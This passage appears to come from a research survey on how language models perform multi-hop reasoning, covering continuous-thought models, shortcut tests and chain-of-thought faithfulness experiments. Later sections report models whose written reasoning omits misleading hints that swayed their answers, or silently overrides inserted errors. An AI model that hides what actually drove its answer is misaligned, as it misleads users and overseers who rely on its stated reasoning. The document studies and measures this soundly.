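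The question comes from ProsQA, a dataset that Hao and colleagues built to require search. Each question describes a graph of invented categories, with 23 nodes and 36 edges on average, and offers two possible answers, only one of which can be reached from the person named. Reaching it takes three to six steps. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered 97.0% of these questions correctly after Coconut training and 77.5% after training to write out its steps.

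### Reading a search from the vectors

To find out what a thought contains, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it continue in words. In their example, the sentence after one thought should be about a category that a person named Alex belongs to directly. They computed each candidate category's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name.

Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, the model gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through grimpus. A model that had committed to lempus would have had to continue from lempus. Hao and colleagues conclude that the first thought kept several paths open, and compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the nodes at one distance before moving further out. Across the test set, probability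 was more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

The models' behaviour on this question fits that account. The model trained to write its steps reached a dead end and invented a link between two categories. Coconut reached the wrong category when it had to start writing after one thought, but solved the problem after two.

However, any language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it chooses one, so a spread of probabilities doesn't by itself show that the model is searching. The model is searching only if the next step uses the less likely candidates. The model can also reread the question at every step, so it could have found rorpus there without using the first thought. A direct test would remove the part of the first thought that represents grimpus and check whether the probability of rorpus falls from 0.87.

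In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the reading on a control model that had the same staged training but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the recycled vectors. Probability again gathered on the correct path. When they kept the recycling but mixed up the training stages, this pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training, which explicitly teaches the model what to write after each number of thoughts.

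Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, read the same kind of vector with the logit lens instead of making the model start a sentence, and got a different result. On five-step questions, the final answer dominated from the beginning. In a model that wrote its steps, the correct next category dominated until the end, when the answer took over.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) suggests that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' analysis was the final answer. That seems unlikely, because the analysis compared categories one or two steps from the person, and the answers are at least three steps away. More likely, a thought can yield either the answer or a plausible next step, depending on how researchers read it.

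### Removing and swapping the thoughts

Hao and colleagues' own results gave reason to doubt that the continuous thoughts caused the improvement. A version with the same staged training but no thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, and one with fixed tokens instead of thoughts scored 96.6%. A version that used thoughts but trained only on the final stage, without gradually replacing the written steps, scored only 76.1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the training schedule. They acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the limiting factor on this task.

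Later studies removed the continuous thoughts from models that had trained with them. Aswal and colleagues did this on ProsQA and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Their comparison includes CODI, which also reasons by feeding vectors back into the model. CODI trains a model to match the internal state of one that writes out its steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

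| | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Ordinary Coconut does almost as well on ProsQA without its thoughts, but it fails on arithmetic without them. When the thoughts were removed from the model trained on mixed stages, its score rose from 30.8% to 39.1%, possibly because it went back to writing its steps. Some of the mixed stages include written steps, and a model trained only to write them scored 41.9%.

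Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoided that complication by directly comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. In four fine-tuned models, removing the thoughts lowered ProsQA accuracy by at most one percentage point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. With Coconut, the thoughts gave no advantage over an immediate answer on ProsQA.

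A model might use its thoughts when it has them and reach its answer another way when it doesn't. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different question and inserted the thoughts from the original one. This didn't restore the original output at all on ProsQA, but on arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts restored more of it than any other intervention.

They also found directions in the ProsQA thoughts that, when amplified up to 100 times, changed the answer more often than random directions did. From this they argue that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. The point is sound, but such a large amplification doesn't show how much a thought normally contributes.

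*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) provides 405 pairs of ProsQA questions that would allow a better swap. Each pair consists of an original question and a version with one sentence changed so that the other option becomes correct. Both versions have the same categories and options. If a model relies on its thoughts, giving it the original question with the thoughts from the altered version should make it switch to the other option.

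In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Swapping Coconut's thoughts changed the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B only from 60.9% to 61.0%, while swapping written steps lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. Swapping the thoughts still changed 17.9% of the answers, so the thoughts had some influence, but not a useful one. The models had learned to use thoughts on logic puzzles about invented categories, which are poor preparation for MMLU. This may explain why the thoughts added so little.

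### Shortcuts in the graph

If a model can solve ProsQA without its thoughts, it may be searching the graph while it reads the question, or it may not be searching at all. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) finds that, because of how the graphs are generated, the correct option tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. A model could use this shortcut to do better than chance by counting the sentences that end in "is a lempus" and "is a scrompus" and choosing the category with the lower count.

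The study tested this by redirecting one or two links off the correct path, which changed the counts but not the answer. Accuracy changed a lot for models that answer directly and for models with fixed tokens, but much less for models with continuous thoughts. This is the best recent evidence for the original account, and the study argues that such models can discover a genuine search algorithm. But avoiding one shortcut doesn't show that a model holds several paths at once, or explain why fine-tuned Coconut does just as well without its thoughts.

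Zhang and colleagues planted a more obvious shortcut in HotpotQA by adding a passage about the correct answer to each training question. The Coconut model they trained on this data scored nearly 100% when the passage favoured the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer. They attribute this reliance on the passage to the continuous thoughts, because it rose sharply in the second round of training, when the thoughts first appeared. But by then the model had also trained longer on the planted passages. The right comparison would have been a model that wrote out its steps throughout the same training.

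### Models that do need their thoughts

The idea of parallel search has a precise theoretical form. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 how a two-layer transformer could make its $i$-th thought the average of the vectors of every node it can reach in $i$ steps:

$$h_i=\frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{v\in V_i}u_v$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of those nodes and $u_v$ is the vector of node $v$. In Ana's graph, the first thought would be the average of the vectors for Bea, Carl and Dan. This is a partial aggregation, like the entity scores in TransferNet, but stored in one vector. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) extends the theory to explain how training could produce such vectors.

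Small models trained from scratch seem to behave somewhat like this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained several on a simplified ProsQA and found that the thoughts put more probability on the correct next node than on its wrong neighbours, which still received a substantial share. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% and a twelve-layer model's from 91.2% to 34.1%.

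These models clearly depend on their thoughts, but the size of the drop is misleading. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so missing information alone can't explain a score of 13.8%. The models were trained to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, a model may name a node near the start of the path instead of either option.

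The benefit of continuous thoughts also depends on the network's shape. With about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without them, while a narrow twelve-layer model scored 72.4% and 70.0%. This fits the theory, because a vector needs enough dimensions to hold many nodes at once. However, researchers can't simply count the paths in a thought. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) considers thoughts in the form of matrices and points out that a matrix's rank doesn't give the number of paths, since several paths can overlap without raising it.

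Training can also make shortcuts harder. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) hides the two options in 75% of its training examples, whereas Coconut always shows them. Intervening on the resulting model showed that its earlier thoughts were necessary. This makes sense, since a model that hasn't been shown the options can't choose between them before it has explored the graph.

A later revision of the Coconut paper keeps the claim about tree search. It cites theoretical work from 2025 to support the claim, but none of the experiments that removed the thoughts from fine-tuned models. The evidence now favours the narrower claim that continuous thoughts can hold several candidates in some small models trained to do this.

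### Decoding arithmetic

In arithmetic, it is easier to separate whether a step can be decoded, whether the decoded step is correct, and whether changing it changes the answer. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's thoughts, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order.

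To check this at scale, they searched for complete gold solutions among the ten most probable tokens at each thought. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found the original gold solution for 54% of correctly answered problems, and some valid solution for 65%. The figure rose to 93% when numbers already in the question no longer had to appear in the thoughts. By that looser standard, three other models had a valid solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers. Solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so chance explains little of these results.

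Across the four models, a gold solution was also present for 24% to 36% of the wrong answers, usually alongside a more strongly represented wrong solution. So even when a correct step can be decoded, the model may not use it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe next changed a number in the question to see whether the decoded result changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could confirm a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if one of three edits had to work for each step, and for 67% if all three had to. This shows that the decoded 30 responds to the 10 and the 3, but they don't claim that the final 70 depends on that 30, which this test doesn't establish.

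The removal experiments show that the thoughts as a whole matter for arithmetic. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero. In several models this changed 10% to 20% or more of the arithmetic answers, but mostly under 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Some of these answers may have changed only because a vector of zeros is unusual.

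The most informative test would replace the decoded 30 with, say, 35 and check whether the answer becomes 75. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 by patching activations in CODI, and confirmed that the model needs the intermediate results.

Even then, the decoded numbers may not form the chain they appear to. Li and colleagues found that changing one step in written reasoning mostly affected the next step, but in Coconut it often affected the last step directly, bypassing those in between. Aswal and colleagues also found that later thoughts matched the gold step in the same position much less well than earlier ones did.

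### Models that repeat their layers

Looped transformers, the layer-repeating models from the previous section, can also reason without words. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) examined one, Huginn-3.5B, which repeats a group of four blocks. They gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and decoded its state after every block.

The logit lens and the "coda lens", which first passes a state through the model's own final two blocks, often decoded the same state differently. After the fourth repeated block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". Someone using only one lens could conclude that the arithmetic comes and goes with every repetition.

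Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, using the most readable block for each method. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should represent 6 before 7. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the final result ranked above the intermediate one from the early repetitions, but the order reversed in most examples around the sixth repetition. Huginn solved only 19% of the full set of problems, so it may not have learned a reliable procedure. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden steps that their methods can't detect.

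*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) suggests that training determines how readable these states are. Ouro, another layer-repeating model, was trained to make a prediction at the end of each loop. At those points, the top decoded token matched the word the model went on to write at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with only 1% to 7% in between. Huginn was trained with a varying number of repetitions, so any of them might have had to produce the output, and its states matched 15% to 25% of the time at every depth. A state may therefore be readable only because training required a prediction there, and an unreadable state may still contain a step that the answer depends on.

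## Written reasoning: checking each stated step

Researchers have to decode a continuous thought before they can judge it, but most language models can also reason in sentences. A model asked where Ana's mother works might write "Ana's mother is Bea. Bea works at the hospital." before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and each sentence in it is a per-step output.

The model can use these sentences when it answers, but it still has the question as input, so it may answer without using them.

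### Matching sentences to a graph

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, checked written steps against Freebase. They had language models write their steps in a fixed format, so that each step corresponds to about one triple. For each step, a program retrieves the ten triples with the most similar wording and scores them:

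$$\text{score}=\frac{\tau+\epsilon_h+\epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the similarity between the step and the triple, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the step names the triple's two entities. A score below 0.7 counts as a factual error.

The formula is much better at catching a wrong entity than a wrong relation. Suppose a model outputs "Ana's mother is Dora", and the closest triple lists Bea as her mother. If the similarity is 0.8 and nothing in the step matches "Bea", the score is (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6, so the program rejects the step. But if the model outputs "Ana's mother is Carl", the triple that lists Carl as her brother contains both names, so the step passes with any similarity of at least 0.1.

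A chain passes if every step matches a triple, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the path leads from the question's entity to a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call such a chain faithful, but they measure a lenient form of step accuracy, because any path to the answer passes, including the one through Carl to the hospital.

The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for answers and for chains that pass. GrailQA is another set of questions about Freebase.

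| | CWQ answers | CWQ chains | GrailQA answers | GrailQA chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

Across all six models, answers scored an average of about 16 points higher than chains on each dataset. Some of this gap comes from errors by the checker. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ and agreed with 95% of those the checker accepted, but the checker had accepted only 84% of the chains they considered valid. Correcting for both errors would raise ChatGPT's chain score to roughly 42 and shrink its gap from 13 points to about 8. The experts didn't review any GrailQA chains, so it is hard to know how much to trust the very low scores there. The checker also rejects a true statement if the fact is missing from Freebase.

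On CWQ, ChatGPT's gap is slightly smaller than that of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which doesn't fit Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the gap widens as models get larger. On GrailQA, the chain scores are so close to zero that the gap mostly tracks answer accuracy, which rises with model size. Adding relation plans to the example prompts, much as RoG plans its paths, improved both scores slightly but left the gap about the same.

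People can grade reasoning that has no fixed format. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, compared 1,080 outputs from six models with the gold steps of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. A chain was "fully correct" if it made exactly the required hops and got each one right. Most models produced fully correct chains for around 80% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, but the larger models did so for only 45% to 65% of the MuSiQue questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gap between answers and chains on MuSiQue, where its answers were very accurate but its chains were much poorer.

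The most common fault was too many hops. A chain with an irrelevant extra hop can still include every required step and state nothing false, so many of the chains that failed this standard may not have misled anyone about the facts. Yadav and colleagues also tried a language model as the grader, but its categories matched the human graders' only 50% to 75% of the time.

### Four hops with known answers

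Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested newer models on 967 four-hop questions with a gold answer for every hop. One question asks about a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven candidates. The gold steps are:

1. George Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
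2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven candidates can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

Models choose from four options for both the whole question and each step. The table gives the percentage correct when each step's question already includes the correct answers to earlier steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
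|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, immediate answer | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written reasoning | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

If GPT-5.4 needed to get all four steps right and its errors were independent, it would answer about 66% of questions correctly with written reasoning. Its actual score is a little higher, which is unsurprising because a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

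To measure how errors carry forward, Gu and colleagues also gave the models their own earlier answers in place of the correct ones. When the models answered immediately, their average error rate on the fourth step was 28.3% with the correct earlier answers and 33.0% with their own. Most of the fourth step's errors therefore occur even when everything before it is right, although Gu and colleagues describe the increase as errors compounding along the chain. The last step is often harder than the earlier ones. In the example, it requires knowing when a party was founded and doing a subtraction.

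The multiple-choice format may also keep some earlier errors from leading to a wrong answer. A model that mistook Shaw for an Englishman could still infer from two of the options, Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil, that the question was about Ireland. Without options, the same mistake would be more likely to produce a wrong answer.

Written reasoning helped most on questions where a model answered every step correctly when asked separately, raising whole-question accuracy by 21.9 points from about 60%. Where three steps were wrong, it made almost no difference (−0.7 points). So written reasoning seems to help models combine facts they already have, but can't supply missing ones.

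Like the sub-questions that Tang and colleagues gave older systems, *Omanic* tests whether a model can produce each intermediate answer when asked. It doesn't grade the sentences the model writes while answering the whole question, and these could contain different mistakes.

### Cutting a chain short and adding a mistake

A chain can contain only correct steps and still have no effect on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests for this that researchers still use. In the first, they cut the chain short and have the model answer immediately. In the second, they insert a mistake into one step and have the model rewrite the rest of the chain before answering.

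A two-hop question from *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how these tests work: who is the head of state of the country where the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen? The correct steps are that Kemper is a citizen of the United States and that its president is Joe Biden (the dataset's answer).

- **Remove both steps.** If the model still answers "Biden", it didn't need the chain.
- **Keep only the first step.** The model now has to make the second hop without writing it down. If it fails here but succeeds with the full chain, the second sentence mattered.
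- **Change the first step to say that Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and let the model continue.** If it uses this step, it should name Croatia's president, Zoran Milanović. If it relies on a shortcut from Kemper's name, it should still answer "Biden".

Lanham and colleagues applied the tests to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They calculated each test's score from the share of answers that stayed the same at each point in the chain. A score of 0 means the edits never changed an answer, and higher scores mean the answers depended more on the chain. The table shows four of the tasks.

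| | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On ARC Easy, the low score for cutting the chain short was nearly inevitable, because a model that is right 96% of the time with and without a chain can give different answers on at most 8% of questions. OpenBookQA, which some later work treats as a multi-hop dataset, is more informative. The model's answers there could have differed on up to 34% of questions, but the chain changed fewer than 10% of them. Adding a mistake had about twice the effect of cutting the chain short, so a false sentence could mislead the model even on questions where it didn't need the correct steps.

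A chain can influence answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA's scores are the second highest of the eight tasks, but the chain raised accuracy by only one point.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could presumably answer more of the questions without a chain. When the researchers controlled the difficulty of addition problems, models also depended less on the chain for the easier ones.

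Lanham and colleagues replaced chains with rows of dots to check whether a chain's length could help regardless of its content. The dots didn't improve accuracy. Greenblatt tested more recent models, which did better with filler text, so the earlier result may no longer hold.

### Difficult questions and newer models

Jia and Mu (2026) ran the false-step test on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the error to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

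| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed false steps more often on tasks they found harder. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operations, while most of the others asserted something false in words. But the pattern holds for changed numbers alone, which Gemma followed 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where the format and edits were the same throughout, the rate varied by subject, from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

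The BIG-Bench Hard figure for Gemma is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the study's automatic labels. Most of the difference came from correct answers that the automatic scoring had missed. The 24% is still higher than the 15% that annotators found for MMLU.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a reasoning model, followed far fewer errors. However, all three models are small, and none of the tasks is a standard multi-hop benchmark. The results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, for which most of these questions are easy. If the pattern continues, those models' answers would depend on the written steps only for even harder questions.

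### When a model ignores a false step

Jia and Mu take these results to show that models start to use their written steps as questions get harder. But a model may also follow a false step because it lacks the information to detect the error. A model that has learned that Kemper is American can override the claim that she is Croatian, but it might still have used a correct first step.

Wu and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiment. They gave eight models completely false chains, such as the one leading to Milanović, and measured the share of correct answers each model lost. On two-hop questions, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 51.9% with its own chain to 7.3%, a loss of 86%. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 lost only 15%, going from 56.3% to 47.9%. Wu and colleagues noticed that models like Mistral usually wrote new reasoning instead of using the false chain, which may explain why its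 chains look unfaithful by this measure.

The scores without any chain support their interpretation. Mistral scored 47.9% with a false chain, slightly more than the 44.0% it scored with no chain, so it seems to have recovered by reasoning again. GPT-J scored 23.1% without a chain, so the false steps misled it. Their measure also counts any wrong answer as evidence that the model used the chain, even though only "Milanović" follows from the false chain. And since that chain already contained his name, a model could copy it without making either hop.

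Barez and colleagues reply that silent correction is a sign of unfaithfulness. If the edited chain contains "Croatia" and the model answers "Biden" without comment, something other than the written steps must have produced the answer. This argument is convincing for the edited chain but less convincing for the original, because a model might rely on its first step whenever the step looks right and fall back on memory only when it looks wrong.

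Whether the model mentions the correction also matters, because a reader who sees "Wait, Kemper is American" can tell why the answer didn't follow from the false step. Jia and Mu had a language model separate such open corrections from silent ones, but the share of recoveries it called silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. The version that gave 89.2% agreed best with two human annotators, so most recoveries were probably silent. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and checks the continued reasoning and the final answer separately, which can reveal corrections that never appear in the text.

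Redundancy is a different problem. If the model can also make both hops internally, its answer can stay the same after the chain is edited, just as the hospital still won in Ana's graph without Bea's score. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses gradients instead of text edits to compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the chain.

Another option is to keep the model from correcting the step. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tests a method that splits a question into sub-questions and answers each one separately. A model that sees only "Who is the head of state of Croatia?" doesn't know that the original question was about Kemper, so it can't replace Croatia with the United States. Of the methods in that study, this one led the model to change its answer most often when the researchers corrupted a step. The method is designed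 to make the written steps matter more, but testing it doesn't show how much they matter when a model writes an ordinary chain.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

A chain can also mislead by omitting something that affected the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to questions from three datasets that they describe as multi-hop, including OpenBookQA. One hint said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. When three small models switched to the suggested answer, their reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, for every dataset and type of hint.

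Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains, which are usually judged unfaithful, are only incomplete, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. In another test, they replaced each chain that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so those chains did affect the outcome. They also found that a chain can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for C, which then lead it to choose C.

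Their other main argument is weaker. They generated many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this reached almost 90% for one model with 16 chains, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 would mention it is $1-0.87^{16}$, or 89%. A user normally sees one chain, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time.

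So "incomplete" may be a better description than "unfaithful", but it won't reassure a user who wants to know whether the model chose C because of the evidence or because of the professor.

Larger reasoning models mention hints more often, though not always where users can see them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The models never mentioned the hint in only 11.8% of these cases, but they left it out of the answer shown to the user in more than half. Many acknowledgements appeared only in the separate reasoning text that these models write first.

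### Testing the tests

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) evaluate faithfulness tests by constructing explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

Their method uses two versions of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the question is whether Ana's mother, Bea, works with patients. One version's prompt includes the fact that Bea works at a hospital, and the other's includes the fact that she works at a dental clinic. Both versions should answer "yes", but an explanation that mentions the hospital is faithful only to the first.

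For multi-hop questions, they started with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with gold supporting facts. GPT-4o wrote two false alternatives to one of the facts behind each question, changed any other facts that depended on it, and wrote an explanation for each alternative. Both alternatives had to lead to the original answer. After checking the results by hand, the researchers had 200 pairs of explanations.

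A faithfulness test $F$ succeeds on a pair if it gives the faithful explanation $u$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v$:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\{F(u)>F(v)\}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, and random scores would give 0.5. The table shows results for five tests on the multi-hop pairs and on a simpler task with one fact per question. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

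| | Multi-hop, Qwen 2.5 7B | Multi-hop, Gemma 2 9B | One fact, Qwen 2.5 7B | One fact, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.490 | 0.465 | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.440 | 0.550 | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.515 | 0.470 | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Rewording | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.490 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |

No test did significantly better than chance on the multi-hop pairs. With 200 pairs, a test has to be right about 57% of the time to beat chance significantly, so the experiment could have missed a slight ability to tell the explanations apart, but probably not a strong one. Even on the simpler task, replacing the chain with dots worked well for Qwen but picked the wrong explanation most of the time for Gemma. Rewording was the most consistent test, beating chance in five of eight comparisons across the study's four tasks,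 though never by much.

Tests that recorded only whether the answer changed did far worse. Cutting the chain short succeeded on 6% of Qwen's multi-hop pairs when scored this way, compared with 49% when scored by the change in probability. If neither edit changes the answer, both explanations get the same score and the formula counts the tie as a failure, so the 6% doesn't mean that unfaithful explanations usually scored higher.

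One weakness of the benchmark is that it assumes each version of the model uses the altered fact. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was easier for the model to predict, and for most multi-hop pairs it was. But almost any sentence is easier for a model to predict when the prompt has just stated the same thing, whether or not the model uses that information to answer.

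The benchmark may also wrongly penalize tests that edit chains. Suppose we give the hospital version of the model a chain in which Bea works at a dental clinic. The model might follow that chain to its answer. Cutting the chain short would then correctly show that the answer depends on it, but the benchmark would count that result as a mistake because the chain contradicts the fact in the prompt. A better benchmark for these tests would use models built either to follow their written steps or to bypass them, and would check whether the tests could distinguish the two.
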